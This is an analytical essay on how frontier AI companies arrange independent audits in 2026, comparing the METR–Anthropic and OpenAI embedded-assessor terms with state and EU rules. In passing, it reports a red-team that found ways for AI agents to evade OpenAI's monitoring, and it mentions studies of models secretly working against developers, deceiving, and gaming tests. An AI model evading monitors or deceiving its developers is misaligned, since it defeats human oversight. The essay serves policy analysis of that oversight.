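METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, worked under different terms for different reviews in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the text the models write while working out an answer. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all METR staff, worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review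 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

Anthropic changed its terms for independent evaluators on 15 October (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto its reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and have narrower rights to publish.

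In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed with Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing is consistent with METR having influenced the filing, but Anthropic gave a different reason, so the record doesn't establish that the review was the cause.

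OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and agreed a separate task with each.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within that run |
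| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, and it is closer to consulting than auditing, since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

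Apollo Research's terms now give OpenAI some control over what Apollo Research publishes. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may tell readers about the refusal and how it limits its conclusions, but not what the missing information is.

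In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

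That reply explains a cautious start, but the access is not like an employee's. Mowshowitz takes the fair view that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners but still has not kept Altman's promise.

### What governments have asked for

Both companies connect their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, whose signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge lets each company choose its own partner. The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI are very different, which suggests that the partner's access is also open to negotiation.

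Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, so there are no findings yet and no record of how strictly the state will respond to bad ones.

Two California bills, as their sponsors proposed them in 2025, took other approaches. Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have voluntarily sought a certificate, which would have given them a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. They would have lost that defence after a bad finding. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required anyone carrying out AI audits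 under state law to enrol with a state agency, and would have let the public report auditors for misconduct.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find an evaluator in time. The companies choose these evaluators themselves. They also agree to give other independent evaluators free access for research after a model's release. The code comes closest to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024, because signatories promise not to take legal action against these evaluators for good-faith testing or publication.

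| | Who picks the auditor | Access | Control over publication | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto | METR can publish it but can't order a change |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and employees | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm employees' statements | Apollo Research can publish it but can't order a change |
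| EU code, after release | The company, from applicants under published criteria | The strongest released version, its reasoning text and a version with the fewest safeguards | The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days | The European Commission can demand changes or impose fines under the AI Act |

Of the three, only the EU code is backed by a public authority that can force a company to act. Even under the code, evaluators' findings can't lead to a penalty unless the Commission takes up the matter.

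### Which features of successful audits these arrangements have

The clearest pattern in earlier audits was that owners acted when a problem was easy to fix, and some problems found in frontier models are easy to fix. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October 2026, describes a three-week test of the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The audit probably contributed to this change, although OpenAI may already have been planning it.

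Other remedies, such as stopping a training run or keeping a finished model off the market, would be very expensive. If an auditor recommended one, the agreements would not oblige the company to follow the recommendation. Companies do sometimes accept such costs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. But they were responding to incidents at AI companies, not to an auditor's warning.

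The reports produced under these agreements have named targets, the company and usually the model, but they mostly lack reproducible numbers. In November, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help other developers speed up, so readers can't recalculate the estimate.

Auditors could also lose access, because it depends on contracts that the company can decline to renew. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI and Apollo Research has four months. The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger California's reporting duty, so an auditor who finds a similar risk before anyone gets hurt may have no law to cite. No public body takes part in either company's agreement, though Illinois and the EU could fill that gap. Journalists have influenced the debate by comparing Altman's promise with the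 programme and asking OpenAI to explain the difference, but the assessors publish their findings themselves.

On this record, the arrangements are likely to get monitoring software and safety tests fixed. They are much less likely to stop a profitable model, unless the auditor's finding reaches a public body that can act on it.

### The case for invited auditors

The best reason to invite an auditor is that an invited auditor can examine a company's systems in more depth than an uninvited one. According to METR's website, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody could have done this without access from the company, and the same is true of a study of OpenAI's largest training run.

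Third-party auditing also lets a trusted evaluator read material that a company says it can't make public, and publish a conclusion about it. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. The commercial reason deserves more suspicion, because a company can call almost any embarrassing fact sensitive. METR's right to say whether a redaction mattered to its findings reduces the problem, but readers still have to trust METR.

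Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it examines, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges believes that METR might have to withdraw altogether if it were held to the independence rules for financial auditors.

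These ties have not stopped METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about the threshold, though it may have withheld other criticisms. The ties exist partly because few people have the skills to audit frontier models, so a stricter rule would leave fewer qualified auditors until the field grows.

The objection that embedded evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But those supervisors represent a government, and a bank can't make them leave. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would break a public promise and attract bad press, but METR would have no right to stay.

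### The case for uninvited auditors

Uninvited auditors choose their own questions. Facchini paid for ordinary access to five companies' models and asked whether the companies' practice of replacing models made audits unreliable. Facchini did not need the companies' approval to ask this, and they could not redact the finding that providers had missed their own notice periods. By contrast, OpenAI's assessors each work on a subject that OpenAI agreed to, with an initial focus on training and internal use, according to the company's announcement.

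Freedom to publish also matters because the science is young. Cotra points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company may even have unintentionally trained its models to do well on the tests. An auditor's private judgement is therefore a poor substitute for evidence that other researchers can examine. Goyal and colleagues' results on lying give some support to her view. Their probes were almost perfect on familiar lies but did badly on unfamiliar ones, so an auditor who published only the first score would have misled readers.

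Uninvited auditors can't see the models and training runs that worry people most, so they would have missed the Hugging Face risk even if they were free to publish. Safe harbours protect a researcher's account and legal position but don't open the company's internal systems. Raji and colleagues' oversight board could give vetted outsiders deeper access without letting the company choose them, but neither company's current agreement works that way.

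Auditors with more access still need repeatable tests. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that such tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Uninvited auditors can also check part of an invited auditor's work. If METR reported that a released model rarely deceived its users, other researchers could test that claim with ordinary accounts, provided the company didn't close them. A contract with METR is therefore no good reason for a company to refuse other auditors legal protection.

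### Artists and affected people

Neither company's programme gives artists a formal role, and art would be little help in testing whether an unreleased model evades its monitors, because no audience could watch it fail. An evocative audit could work well for a public chatbot that encourages a delusion or gives a distressed user dangerous advice over weeks of conversation. A recording would also remain after the model was retired, whereas many other kinds of evidence now depend on the model still being available. But once the model was retired, nobody could find out how often it had failed in that way.

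People harmed by these systems know things that internal auditors don't. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that audits should cover, and Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over harm from chatbots. A company's records may contain a user's conversation with a chatbot but not what happened to the user afterwards. Users and their families can supply both, as Uber's drivers supplied information about their pay. A public incident reporting system like the one Raji and colleagues proposed in 2022 would let such accounts influence what auditors examine first.

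Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face, a victim of a frontier AI incident, about Hugging Face working as an evaluator. Hugging Face has the technical staff to do the work, and an AI company has an obvious reason to want its help. A family suing over a chatbot has neither advantage, so it is more likely to get answers from a court than from an auditor the chatbot's developer invited.
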